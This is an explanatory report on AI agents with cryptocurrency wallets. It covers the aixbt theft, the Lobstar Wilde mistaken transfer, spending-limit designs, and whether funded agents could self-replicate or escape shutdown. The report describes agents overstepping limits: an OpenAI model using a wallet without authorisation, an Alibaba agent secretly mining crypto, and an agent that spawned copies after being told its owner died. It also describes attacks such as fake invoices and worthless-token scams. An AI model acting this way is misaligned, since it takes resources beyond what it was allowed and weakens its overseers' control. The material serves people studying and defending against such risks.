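aixbt posts about cryptocurrency markets on X and runs on the agent platform Virtuals. On 18 March 2025, it sent about 55 ETH to an attacker. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*, the bot's overseer, known as 0rxbt, called this a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes the reported sequence. The intruder entered the bot's control panel at two in the morning, Coordinated Universal Time, and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the bot then transferred the ether.

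The aixbt thief broke into the operator's panel and could then give the agent orders as its operator. In the first Freysa game, players wrote to the agent as members of the public, and the model had instructions to distrust such messages. A model that refused its operator's orders would be useless to its owner. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, also mentions malicious prompts, which makes the theft sound like the Freysa game. The terms "prompt injection" and "command injection" describe only the orders that followed the break-in.

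The reports do not establish whether the model processed the request or the software carried out a queued command without involving the model. They also rely heavily on 0rxbt, who had a reason to prefer the explanation that a login was stolen over the explanation that the agent had been tricked. The Block wrote that the loss appeared to be "either a scam or an exploit". Only the panel's access logs could show whether an outsider or an insider ordered the transfer.

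After the theft, the operators changed keys and upgraded their security. A second login factor might have kept the intruder out. The operators could also have separated the panel that manages posts from the payment controls, so that a stolen login for one would not give access to the other.

### Lobstar Wilde: a forgotten balance

In February 2026, the agent Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens and sent its entire holding of them instead. Its builder, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) identifies him as an OpenAI employee.

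Pash built the agent on OpenClaw and gave it an X account and $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. ForkLog reports that the agent's task was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, directed trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged for money on X.

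The failure began when the agent produced a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The call stayed in the conversation history, so the provider rejected every later request that included it. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to files and then summarises the conversation. The crash prevented both steps, and Pash had to start a new session.

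The agent still had the files that described its personality and tools. It read its old conversation logs and recovered its habit of giving tokens to beggars. But it did not recover the fact that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR, because it had never saved this to a file.

An X user called treasure David then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only afterwards checked its balance. It took all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them. The correct calculation was

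tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before the purchase

The blockchain had recorded the purchase and both balances, so ordinary code could have looked up the number of tokens bought and passed it to the transfer function. This would have prevented the error without giving the agent a better memory.

Some observers instead blamed a misplaced decimal point. ChainCatcher describes the theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283, a thousand times as many. This is less convincing, because such an error would have matched the agent's whole holding only by coincidence. Also, 4 SOL would have bought about 38,000 tokens at the most commonly reported valuation, not 52,439, although the price was moving quickly. Pash's explanation accounts for the amount, but it is his own reconstruction. The agent later wrote that it had meant to send $4, which is a different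 figure.

Edge & Node's *The 450000 lesson no one asked for* leaves open the possibility that the episode was a marketing stunt. The publicity helped the agent by raising the token's price by about a third and bringing trading fees into the wallet, which by Pash's account held over $300,000 at the end of the day. That benefit is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that anyone staged the mistake.

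### What were the tokens worth?

Pash puts the value of the lost tokens at about $450,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788, and ForkLog gives about $250,000. Such figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, which may come from a trade of a few hundred dollars. Someone who tries to sell 5% of a token's supply soon runs out of buyers at that price. If buyers are offering $50,000 in total, the seller cannot get more than that.

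The recipient sold tokens for about $40,000. Whale Alert says he sold only part of them, while Edge & Node says he sold "the stack" almost immediately, before buyers disappeared. The $40,000 is about 9% of the quoted $441,788, but if he sold only part, he also kept tokens of uncertain value.

The agent's own loss is just as hard to express in one number. The agent had paid about $300 for the tokens it meant to give and had received nearly all the others for free. It lost the chance to sell them, but would have faced the same shortage of buyers as treasure David. The headline loss of $450,000 is therefore not comparable with the 55 ETH that aixbt lost, which the thief could have sold for close to the full price.

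### Deception, error and stolen access

These cases call for different remedies, so it helps to sort them by the failure that made the loss possible.

| What failed | Example | Safeguard that addresses it | Measure that would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believed a false claim | First Freysa game | Code that checks the payment against fixed rules | Safer storage for the private key |
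| The agent made its own mistake | Lobstar Wilde | Code that takes the amount from the purchase record | A filter for malicious messages |
| Someone stole the operator's access | aixbt, by its operator's account | Stronger logins, and a second person's approval for large payments | A model that is harder to persuade |

The uncle story may well have been a lie, but Lobstar Wilde belongs under error because the agent would have sent the same excessive amount to someone with a real emergency. The Virtuals hack that Patlan and colleagues mention, in which intruders altered agents' character files, probably belongs with aixbt because in both cases outsiders gained a power meant for the operator.

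Edge & Node criticises Lobstar Wilde's design for having no hard limit on transaction size. Such a limit could have reduced the loss in all three examples, but in the aixbt case only if the intruder could not raise it from the same control panel.

Neither of the two losses outside games came from a stranger persuading a model to make a payment. Two well-known incidents cannot show how common each cause is, so this kind of loss may not be rare.

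### Why nobody can calculate a loss rate

A loss rate would be the amount agents lost in a period divided by the amount they held. Neither figure is available.

Strange losses by famous bots are overrepresented in the public record. Pash's agent announced its mistake in a post that had 600,000 views. Someone whose private trading agent loses $200 has little reason to tell anyone, and a company may prefer to keep a larger loss quiet. Incident databases that draw on press reports have the same bias. Searching the blockchain does not solve the problem, because a mistaken payment looks the same as an intended one. Anyone with a complete list would still have to decide whether to count the Lobstar Wilde loss as $40,000 or $450,000.

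The amount that agents hold is equally uncertain. Anyone can see the balance at an address, but not whether an agent controls it. Owners can declare this in a public registry, but Hodge reports that most do not and that nobody verifies the declarations.

The x402 totals cannot substitute for these balances because they measure spending, not the money held in wallets. Neither loss was an x402 payment either, so dividing the losses by those totals gives meaningless percentages. The quoted value of the two losses, about $548,000, is 1% of the $52.7 million that has passed through x402 and more than 350% of the $150,000 that passes Hodge's strict test.

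A wallet provider such as Coinbase could calculate a loss rate for its own customers if it knew which of their wallets were controlled by agents. It can see balances and payments, but customers would still have to report which payments they had not wanted.

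## Which limits still hold when the model is fooled?

Nobody yet knows how often an agent will make a bad payment, but its owner can limit the losses. The safest approach is to assume that the model will sometimes request a bad payment, and to control signing with code that the model cannot change. A limit of $200 a day works the same way whether the request came from a forged invoice or the model's own bad arithmetic, so the owner doesn't have to predict what will go wrong.

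### A hidden key can still sign

Many wallet vendors advertise that the agent never sees the private key. This is useful because a thief with the key can ignore every rule in the agent's software. But a deceived agent can still request a signature, and the signing program will provide it unless someone has given the program rules to check. Alqithami therefore treats the ability to sign like the key itself, because either one gives its holder control of the assets.

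Lightspark, a payments company, documents a delegated key that can sign for a wallet in place of the main one. The owner can revoke this key, but the public interface has no way to limit it to certain amounts or recipients. Until the owner revokes it, anyone with access to the delegated key can request a payment of any size to any recipient, even though the main key stays secret.

### Limits that a company enforces

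Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets in February 2026. Reppel and Nickerson (2026) explain in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that the keys stay in TEEs on Coinbase's infrastructure, and that developers can cap each transaction and the total for a session. A session cap limits the overall loss only if the agent can't start another session. According to Coinbase, the service checks the limits before any transaction and blocks transfers to addresses on US sanctions lists. The sanctions screening does little against an ordinary thief, who can quickly create a new address.

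A deceived model cannot skip these checks, because they run on Coinbase's machines. But the blockchain does not enforce them. It would accept any payment that Coinbase signed, including one over the limit, so the owner depends on the company to apply the rules correctly.

Coinbase's developer platform, on which these wallets run, also lets developers write more detailed rules. According to Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, the service checks the rules in order, applies the first one that matches, and rejects the request if none does. Rejection is a good default because if a developer forgets a case, the service blocks an honest payment instead of allowing a theft.

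The rules can still be weak. One sample policy from Coinbase accepts every recipient except two listed addresses, so a thief can use any other address. Another limits transactions to 2 ETH. On its own, this limit allows USDC transfers of any amount because they carry no ether, and ElizaOS's signing service has the same gap. The platform can also sign a bare hash, which does not reveal the amount or recipient, so a developer who permits this lets the agent bypass the other rules.

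### Limits on the agent's own machine

The cryptocurrency payments company MoonPay (2026) launched the Open Wallet Standard in March with contributions from PayPal, Circle and others. The standard keeps the wallet on the user's computer, and the owner gives the agent an access token with policies attached. When the agent requests a signature, the software checks the policies, decrypts the key, signs, and wipes the key from memory. Ledger Insights' *MoonPay opensources wallet standard for AI agents with help from PayPal, Ethereum* calls this a genuine improvement on leaving keys in settings files. It also notes that signing happens in the same process as the agent's code, a weakness listed as "not fully mitigated" in the standard's own threat table.

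Open Wallet Standard's *ows-core 1.4.0* has only three built-in rules. They limit which blockchains the agent may use, set the date its access ends, and limit which contracts may appear in a certain kind of signed message. An owner who wants a spending cap or a list of allowed recipients has to supply a separate program. In version 1.2.0, Open Wallet Standard's *key_ops.rs* gave such a program a blank recipient, a blank amount and a daily total of zero, so the program would have had to decode the raw transaction and keep its own daily total.

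Open Wallet Standard's *ows-lib 1.3.1* also has the opposite default to Coinbase's, allowing any request that no rule denies. If the only policy is "Base only until April", a sample from the project's documentation, an agent could send its whole balance to a stranger, as long as it did so on Base and before April.

A more serious problem is that the token can decrypt the key. When the owner creates a token, the software makes a second encrypted copy of the wallet's secret, which anyone with the token can decrypt. One of the project's tests in *key_ops.rs* does this without checking any policy. An agent that can only call a signing function cannot decrypt the copy, but an attacker's message could trick an agent that can run commands and read files into decrypting the key and sending it to the attacker.

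The policies also apply only to requests made with a token. Open Wallet Standard's *Node.js SDK* makes the wallet's passphrase optional, and without one, any program with access to the wallet's files can sign as the owner.

Running the signer as a separate process helps if the agent cannot read the signer's files or log in as the owner. WDK, a wallet toolkit, runs its wallet as a background program that accepts connections only from the same user account on the computer. This blocks other users but not an agent running under the owner's account. The agent needs its own account or, better, its own machine.

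### Limits that several parties or the blockchain enforce

Splitting the key into shares protects it from someone who breaks into one server, but it does not stop a deceived agent if every server signs whatever the agent sends. In the system that Silence Laboratories describes, each server independently checks who sent a request and which rules apply to that sender, and helps sign only if those rules allow the transaction. An intruder who disables the check on one server still needs the others to help sign. But if the owner writes a bad rule, every server applies it.

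A smart account moves the limits onto the blockchain. A smart contract holds the money and releases it only for requests that satisfy its rules. The owner keeps the main key somewhere safe and gives the agent a session key, a revocable key that can sign only certain transactions for a limited time.

*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) sets out an Ethereum standard for such wallets. The owner registers a policy that specifies the agent's address, the permitted actions and contracts, a maximum value per transaction, start and end times, and optionally a daily maximum. To make a payment, the agent signs a request that refers to the policy, and the contract executes the request only if it complies with the policy. The contract must also look up the agent's risk score in a separate system and reject the request if the score is too high. The field for this threshold is called "minVerificationScore"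 although it sets a maximum, which could easily mislead a developer.

Every computer that runs the network applies the contract's code, so a thief who steals the session key faces the same limits as the agent. The limits also still apply if the company that made the wallet closes. But anyone who finds a bug in the contract can exploit it, and the bug may be difficult to fix.

ERC-8196 has the same gap for stablecoins, because it measures its limits in ether and its list of approved destinations contains contracts, not the recipients paid through them. The wallet's developer has to add code that reads the real recipient and amount from the call's data.

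| Design | Where the limits run | Who could loosen them |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | Coinbase's infrastructure | Whoever controls the developer's account, or Coinbase |
| Open Wallet Standard | The agent's own machine | Any program that can edit the wallet's files |
| Silence Laboratories | Each server with a key share | Whoever the policy allows to change it |
| ERC-8196 smart account | The blockchain | The owner, and anyone who can upgrade the contract |

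### Who can raise the limit?

A spending limit is useless if a deceived agent can raise it before making a payment. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* says that the wallets' policies hold "even in the event of credential compromise". But a developer can create a credential with permission to change the policies, and a thief who steals it can change them before making a payment. The agent's server should have only a credential without this permission.

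Circle lets owners of its agent wallets set limits per transaction, day, week and month, and emails a second one-time code to confirm each change. The emailed code works well unless the agent can read the owner's email, which AI assistants are commonly asked to do. The limits apply only on live networks, so an owner can't try them first with test money.

Other products have exceptions to their limits. Dynamic, a wallet provider, has a setting that lets a signer edit or remove its own restrictions. That may suit a person who wants a reminder not to overspend, but it defeats the purpose of a limit on an agent. At Turnkey, requests that the "root quorum" approves bypass the policies. Owners need a way to recover funds that a rule has blocked, but the agent's credentials must not count towards that approval.

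If raising a limit takes 24 hours and triggers a message to the owner, the owner has time to cancel a change they did not request. The same method works for unusually large payments, but not for purchases the agent has to make at once.

### What can a $10,000 wallet lose?

A signer that rejects any payment above $50 stops a single disastrous transfer, such as Lobstar Wilde's, but an attacker who has fooled the model can keep asking for smaller ones. If the wallet holds $10,000 in USDC, 200 payments of $50 will empty it, which takes less than four minutes at one payment a second.

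A daily limit gives the owner time to react. If the wallet can send at most $200 in any 24 hours and the owner stops it after three days, the attacker gets at most $600. In general,

maximum loss = the smaller of the balance and (daily limit × days until someone stops the agent)

The possible loss depends as much on the number of days as on the daily limit. An attacker who goes unnoticed for a month can take $6,000, so a longer-term limit is useful too.

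| Limits on the wallet | Most it can lose in 3 days | Most it can lose in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per payment | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $200 per day | $600 | $6,000 |
| $200 per day and $1,000 per 30 days | $600 | $1,000 |
| $200 per day, with only $500 in the wallet | $500 | $500 |

The last row needs no clever software, but it fails if another program refills the wallet automatically.

These figures depend on how the limit is implemented. If the daily limit resets at midnight, an attacker can spend $200 just before midnight and another $200 just after. A 72-hour period can include parts of four calendar days, so the loss can reach $800. Silence Laboratories notes that a system can check a limit on one payment by looking at that payment alone, but has to track earlier requests to enforce a running total. If the signer loses that record in a restart, or two servers keep separate counts,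 the agent can spend the limit twice. A smart account avoids this by storing the total on the blockchain.

The owner may not recover even a small loss. In July 2026, MoonPay launched PayBox, a shopping wallet for Claude and ChatGPT users. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear how PayBox would handle mistaken or fraudulent purchases.

### What an approved list leaves open

Suppose the owner also restricts payments to three suppliers and one exchange. A message like the one that won the first Freysa game would then fail, because the attacker's address is not on the list. A fake invoice can still make the agent pay a real supplier twice, but an outsider gains nothing, and the supplier can return the money.

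The exchange is harder to secure. An attacker can create a worthless token, offer it for sale there, and persuade the agent that it is a bargain. The agent buys $200 worth, and the attacker, who owns most of the supply, collects the money. The exchange is on the list and the purchase is within the daily limit, so every check passes. By repeating this daily, the attacker can still take $600 over three days.

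To prevent this, the signer has to check the trade as well as the exchange. If it allows trades only between USDC and ether, and only at prices within 1% of an independent price, a wallet that trades $200 a day can lose about $2 a day to bad prices, or $6 in three days. The wallet may lose more if the price of ether falls, but the owner chose that risk. The signer should also check who receives the purchased tokens, because many exchange contracts let the buyer send them to any address.

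Permissions to spend are a more dangerous gap. A wallet can authorise another address to withdraw its USDC later, and exchanges often need this to complete a trade. Granting the permission moves no money, so a simple cap counts it as zero. But if a deceived agent grants an attacker permission to withdraw $10,000, the attacker can take the full amount without another signature from the wallet. Even a smart account cannot stop the withdrawal, because it happens in the USDC contract. The signer therefore has to count a permission as a payment of the full amount. It has to do the same for the signed authorisations that agents use for x402 payments, which a rule that covers only transactions may miss.

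The best measurements of such checks come from the APort Vault replay, where no forbidden payment got past the authorisation layer at the three levels that restricted recipients. This is strong evidence that ordinary code can enforce a list of permitted recipients even when messages fool the model. But the replay counted only payments to forbidden recipients, so it would not have detected a bad purchase from a permitted one.

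### Asking a person first

A person can catch some payments that fit all the rules but make no sense. Ekubo's *Signing policies* describes a wallet that starts with no rules and holds every transaction for the owner's review. The owner can add rules that allow, deny or require review of particular kinds of call. If a transaction contains several calls, the strictest result applies to the whole transaction, so an agent can't get a suspicious call approved by bundling it with a harmless one.

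Reviewing every payment soon becomes impractical. If an agent makes 100 small payments a day and each takes 20 seconds to review, its owner spends more than half an hour a day on reviews. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the owner sees a bad one about every ten days. Many people will start to press "approve" without reading, so the review no longer protects them.

Asking for confirmation also delays the work when nobody is there to answer. This is presumably why agents in the CrAIBench tests, which had no human users, completed far fewer ordinary tasks when they had to ask. An owner who is asleep or in a meeting can expect similar delays. The tests also cannot show how carefully people read the requests they do answer.

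Requiring human approval only for large payments keeps the number of requests down. But if the threshold is $50 per payment, an attacker can have the agent make many payments of $49, so the threshold should also apply to the day's total. The approval request also has to come from the signer, which can show the actual recipient and amount. If a deceived model writes the request, it will describe the payment incorrectly.

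Another approach is to ask the user to approve the agent's limits once, in advance. On the blockchain Abstract, a user of the command-line wallet approves a key for the agent's device and the scope of what the agent may do, and the software checks later requests against that scope. Users are more likely to read the request when there is only one, but they may approve far too broad a scope to save trouble later.

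### Taking the permission back

Owners forget about old permissions, so it helps if they expire automatically. Cobo, which makes wallets for institutions, requires an end condition whenever an agent is granted access. In its example, access ends after 12 transactions or 90 days, whichever comes first.

An owner who notices a theft needs to revoke the agent's access at once. A company such as Coinbase can presumably stop signing within seconds if its service is working and the owner can log in. The owner of a smart account can revoke access without the company, but has to submit a transaction and wait for the network to process it, and the agent may spend more in the meantime.

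Revoking an agent's access stops only future signatures. An exchange or a thief that already has permission to withdraw USDC keeps it until the owner cancels that permission separately. If an attacker has used an Open Wallet Standard token to decrypt the private key, deleting the token doesn't stop them from using the key. The owner has to move the money to a new address before the attacker takes it.

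### What tight limits cost

Some of the most attractive uses of an agent depend on the freedom that these limits remove. Reppel and Nickerson give the example of an agent that finds a better interest rate at three in the morning and moves the money without asking. With a limit of $200 a day, moving $10,000 would take fifty days. If the agent were trying to leave a failing investment, the limit could cost the owner more than a thief would. Similarly, a shopping agent restricted to a short list of approved shops can't buy from the cheapest seller if that seller isn't on the list.

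*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that these systems are valuable because they let people safely delegate more actions, not because they give agents as much freedom as possible. The owner of the interest-rate agent, for example, could let it move any amount between two lending services the owner has checked, as long as every withdrawal returns to the owner's wallet, and keep payments to anyone else under $50 a day. A fooled agent might then choose the worse interest rate, but it could not send strangers more than the daily limit allows. The owner would still bear the risk that an approved service fails or is hacked, which no limit on the agent can remove.

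## Does a wallet give an AI system power it would otherwise lack?

Spending limits mainly protect a wallet's owner, and only if the owner sets them. Marino and Juels are more concerned about harm to other people. They argue that agents with access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts can cause new kinds of harm that would not arise if the same agents used ordinary money.

Marino and Juels give the example of an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme, using a smart contract to collect money from new investors and pay it to earlier ones. When too few people join, the latest investors lose money. The operator did not ask for fraud but did not rule it out either. Marino and Juels expect agents to find such shortcuts often, because money helps with almost any goal, including non-financial ones.

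### Four properties and three harms

The argument rests on four properties of blockchains:

1. Sovereignty: no bank or government controls the ledger, so in general nobody can freeze an account or halt a payment.
2. Immutability: once the network has accepted a payment or a contract, nobody can normally reverse or delete it.
3. Pseudonymity: the ledger shows addresses, not the names of the people or programs behind them.
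4. Trustless exchange: a contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can deal with each other without trust or a court.

The first harm, which Marino and Juels call autonomy, is that people may be unable to stop an agent from doing damage on a blockchain, or to undo the damage afterwards. In the example, the operator might discover the fraud and turn off the agent's server, but the contract would remain on the blockchain and could keep taking money from new victims. If the agent were still running, it could use the proceeds to pay for something worse.

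The second harm is anonymity. Victims would see the contract's address but might have no way to find the agent that created it, so nobody could stop that agent from starting another scheme. Researchers would also struggle to count such cases. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of agents that invest in cryptocurrency, covers 11 agent treasuries whose trading is publicly attributable and reports that, even for these, it was difficult to distinguish trades by an autonomous agent from trades that involved a person.

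The third harm, automaticity, is that an agent can use a contract to recruit people. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that bets its profits on the deaths of politicians, then publishes a contract offering a reward for killing them. A criminal who would never trust an anonymous client might trust the contract, and the offer would stand even after the agent was shut down.

This last scenario needs more than a wallet, because the contract depends on an outside service to report whether the crime took place. Allen and colleagues suggest that such a service could use a language model to judge news reports, and that a responsible provider could refuse suspicious requests. They also warn that criminals might set up a service that accepts every request.

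### A wallet automates payments

Allen and colleagues reject the claim that a wallet lets an agent "survive" on its own, since it makes the agent neither more intelligent nor harder to shut down. The wallet automates payments, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each one. Without a wallet, the agent in the example could still have designed the pyramid scheme and written the contract, but it would have needed someone to put the contract on the blockchain and pay the fee.

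Agents can also automate payments through banks and card networks, but the survey acknowledges that blockchains have one advantage. They generally process an agent's payment the same way as a person's, whereas a company that runs a payment system can reject payments from agents.

The two works give different impressions of how much a wallet changes, although Juels co-wrote the first and co-edited the survey, and the survey itself warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents". The difference depends on whether, in practice, an agent with money can keep itself running and whether anyone can stop its payments.

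### Can an agent pay for its own computing?

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes blockchain infrastructure for agents. Contrary to the survey, it claims that agents need financial autonomy to stop depending on "human sponsors", and that an agent with income could rent its own computing and hire other agents.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a test for when an agent can fund itself. Over a chosen period, its expected revenue must at least equal its costs:

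E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

An agent's costs include running the model (inference) and the computing wasted on failed attempts (retries). The paper cites one builder's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. The AI company MiniMax says its model can run for about a dollar an hour. At that price, a week of continuous work would cost about $168, leaving a profit of about $32. But Qu and colleagues note that agents built on frameworks such as OpenClaw can cost far more to run, which would turn the profit into a loss.

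Even a profitable agent stops if its hosting company turns off the server. To survive that, it would have to copy itself to other machines faster than people shut the copies down. Allen and colleagues cite two evaluations of self-copying. In one, models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In the other, by Black and colleagues, models could rent cloud servers and write self-copying programs but did not complete the whole process on outside machines. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

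*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that models are also weak at keeping copies of themselves running reliably and at getting past realistic security. It suggests that models could overcome these weaknesses within a few generations. Such results from 2025 probably understate what current models can do.

The difficulty with identity checks is where a wallet could matter most, because some companies sell computing for cryptocurrency without asking who is buying. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a program that depends on such a seller. EternalSeedBox distributes freely licensed videos from rented servers. Each copy of the program has its own Bitcoin wallet and checks its finances every twelve hours:

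- If its server has less than two days of paid time left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest other copy and lets the rental expire.
- If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
- If it can afford a new copy and still keep a reserve, it rents another server, installs itself there and gives the new copy 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.

Dogariu and Pouwelse tested EternalSeedBox on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, it grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days. Because the income was simulated, the test shows that software can spend money to stay online, but not that it can earn the money. EternalSeedBox follows fixed rules and does not use a language model to decide what to do.

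Its creator still has a great deal of power over it. Every copy checks a public code repository once a minute and installs any new version, so whoever controls the repository could shut down all the copies with one update. Dogariu and Pouwelse are working on a system that would let users vote on updates instead.

The copies also differed in how large a reserve they kept before reproducing. Each new copy inherited this setting with small random changes. Copies with smaller reserves reproduced faster, and larger reserves did not give the expected protection against pauses in income. This is a mild version of a danger that *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes, in which copies that earn more or evade detection better gradually replace the others.

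### Agents that tried to earn a living

Some agents that use language models have bought their own computing. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* describes Molty21, a bot that rented a server in February 2026, bought credits for an AI model and started a second bot. Its developer, Roland Bewick, says that no person intervened. The bot paid with Bitcoin that the article calls its pocket money, which suggests that it was given the money rather than earning it. The second bot began doing marketing for Alby, which made the first bot's wallet, so the story was also good publicity for the company.

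In the same month, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton as the first AI that "earns its existence". According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, Automaton starts with money in a wallet and has to cover all its costs by building products and serving customers. The experiment ends if the balance reaches zero, and a profitable agent can pay for a copy of itself. This is how the system is supposed to work, not evidence that it has made a profit.

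Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to Automaton. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports his view that increasing the distance between humans and AI is bad for the world. He also argued that such an agent is not sovereign if it relies on models run by companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies could stop serving it however much money it had. An agent could avoid this by renting a machine and running a model that anyone can download, but it would then depend on the machine's owner.

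The Korean news article *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, published by OhmyNews, describes an experiment by a developer called Vechen, who told several agents that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. According to Vechen, one of them, running on Gemini 4 Neon, checked its bank balance and the date its AI subscription would expire. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet, created about 40 other agents and entered them in online competitions, including one for very small chess programs. These agents won about $5 in 30 hours.

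The AI still seems to have depended on humans, although Vechen concluded that it no longer needed them. The work of some 40 agents earned about 17 cents an hour, and the subscription that kept them running was already in place. Vechen had also written the software that let the agent schedule its own work and change its own code. The agent stopped working when Vechen cut off its internet connection, its cloud account and the site where it earned money. This is Vechen's own report, and nobody appears to have verified it.

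Agents have received much larger sums from people who buy tokens associated with them. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* found that 11 agent treasuries held over $30 million in profits on assets they had not yet sold, while the 925,323 people who held the agents' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. This money could pay for a lot of computing, but it depends on continued enthusiasm for a token, and people rather than the agents may have made many of the trades. An agent with money can also still need human help. Lobstar Wilde's builder, for example, had to restart the agent after a crash.

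Agents may also take resources without permission. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed tokens to pay fees on the Sepolia test network. When it failed to get free ones, it used a funded wallet without authorisation. The tokens had little real value. Marino and Juels also mention an agent under development at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. In both cases, withholding a wallet would not have kept the agent away from cryptocurrency.

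An agent with money could also pay people to do what software cannot. The website RentaHuman lets agents hire people for physical tasks. Qu and colleagues worry that self-funding agents could eventually employ workers on a large scale, but they give no example of an agent that has paid a worker from its own earnings.

None of these cases shows an agent built on a language model covering its computing costs from its own earnings for a sustained period without its operator's help. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of this so far. They argue that one narrow task that pays slightly more than it costs would be enough, even if the agent is not good at every job or always profitable, and that falling computing prices make such a task easier to find.

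### Can anyone stop the payments?

The companies that issue stablecoins can block payments in their own tokens. A stablecoin contract such as USDC's has a list of blocked addresses, which the issuer can add to, and the contract rejects any transfer to or from an address on it. According to Marino and Juels, some stablecoin contracts also let the issuer confiscate tokens. Blocking works even if a trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the agent's key, because the contract rejects the transfer even when the signature is valid.

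If the pyramid scheme used USDC, Circle could block its contract. Nobody could invest any more, and the agent could not collect its profits. The block would also trap any money still in the contract, so the victims would not automatically get it back. If the scheme used ether, no company could block it, because ether has no issuer.

Freezing also takes time, because someone has to notice the fraud, identify the right address and convince the issuer to act. Before that happens, an agent can exchange its USDC for ether or move it to a new address. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite these controls.

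Identity checks are another obstacle for an agent turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Regulated exchanges have to identify their customers, and so do many services that hold keys for other people. The ledger is public, so investigators can sometimes follow stolen funds to an exchange and ask who owns the account. An agent can avoid these checks by using an exchange in a country with weak rules, or a mixer, which combines many people's funds to hide where each payment came from. It may not need an exchange if it can pay for what it needs in cryptocurrency. EternalSeedBox, for example, is designed to pay for its servers in Bitcoin.

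Many sellers don't want agents as customers. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent made by Meta, about two weeks after its launch in September 2026. Meta said that users had to approve every purchase, but Amazon could not verify this. JPMorgan Chase has also barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. The company Proof has proposed a protocol called x401, which would let a website require evidence that a person with a verified government ID is behind an agent. An agent without such a person could still hold money but could spend it in fewer places.

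Hui Gong's chapter *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes a similar divide in financial services. A bank settles who is liable before it lets software trade on a customer's behalf, whereas software with a blockchain address can borrow, lend or trade immediately. Gong adds that this difference does not make blockchain finance safer or better.

A wallet therefore gives an agent real but limited power. Marino and Juels are right that nobody can reliably stop payments in ether or Bitcoin. People can still interfere with the agent before and after a payment by turning off its server, refusing to run its model or declining to sell to it. A harmful contract is a more serious problem because, once it is on the blockchain, it doesn't depend on the agent's server, its model or anyone willing to sell to it.

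### Who is legally responsible?

The law does not currently treat an AI agent as a person who can owe money or break a contract. Qu and colleagues explain that responsibility usually falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated the system. They cite a 2025 Florida case about a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to proceed. The case did not concern payments, and the ruling did not establish that the developers were liable, but it shows a court treating them as potentially responsible. Gong similarly assumes that every agent acts for a person or institution.

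Financial regulators also look for a responsible person or company. In the United States, 2013 guidance from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) treats those who exchange virtual currency for others or administer it as money transmitters, but not those who simply use it. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent with its own key, paying other agents directly, may never deal with the businesses to which regulators apply most of their rules.

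Regulators have tried to extend these rules. In 2019, FinCEN classified services that mix coins to hide their origin as money transmitters. Prosecutors later brought cases in the United States and the Netherlands over the mixer Tornado Cash. According to the survey, the argument in these cases was about whether the defendants had run a service, not whether they had written the original code. An agent makes that distinction harder to apply. If someone tells an agent to earn money and the agent sets up an illegal exchange, it is unclear whether that person operates the exchange.

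More changes if no person can use the key. A court can normally order a defendant to return money and penalize one who refuses, but if an agent's key exists only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), its maker may be unable to obey. The maker could presumably still owe damages from other assets, having chosen to launch the agent. But if the maker is unknown, bankrupt or dead, victims may have nobody to sue, even though they can see the agent's money on the ledger.

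Copying makes responsibility harder to trace, because if an agent's copies change their own strategies, a later copy may behave very differently from the program the developer released. Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal identity, similar to a company's, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. Because people might then use agents to avoid responsibility for their own actions, they favour making an agent's assets available to pay for harm while keeping people liable if they played a material part in deploying the agent or profited from it.

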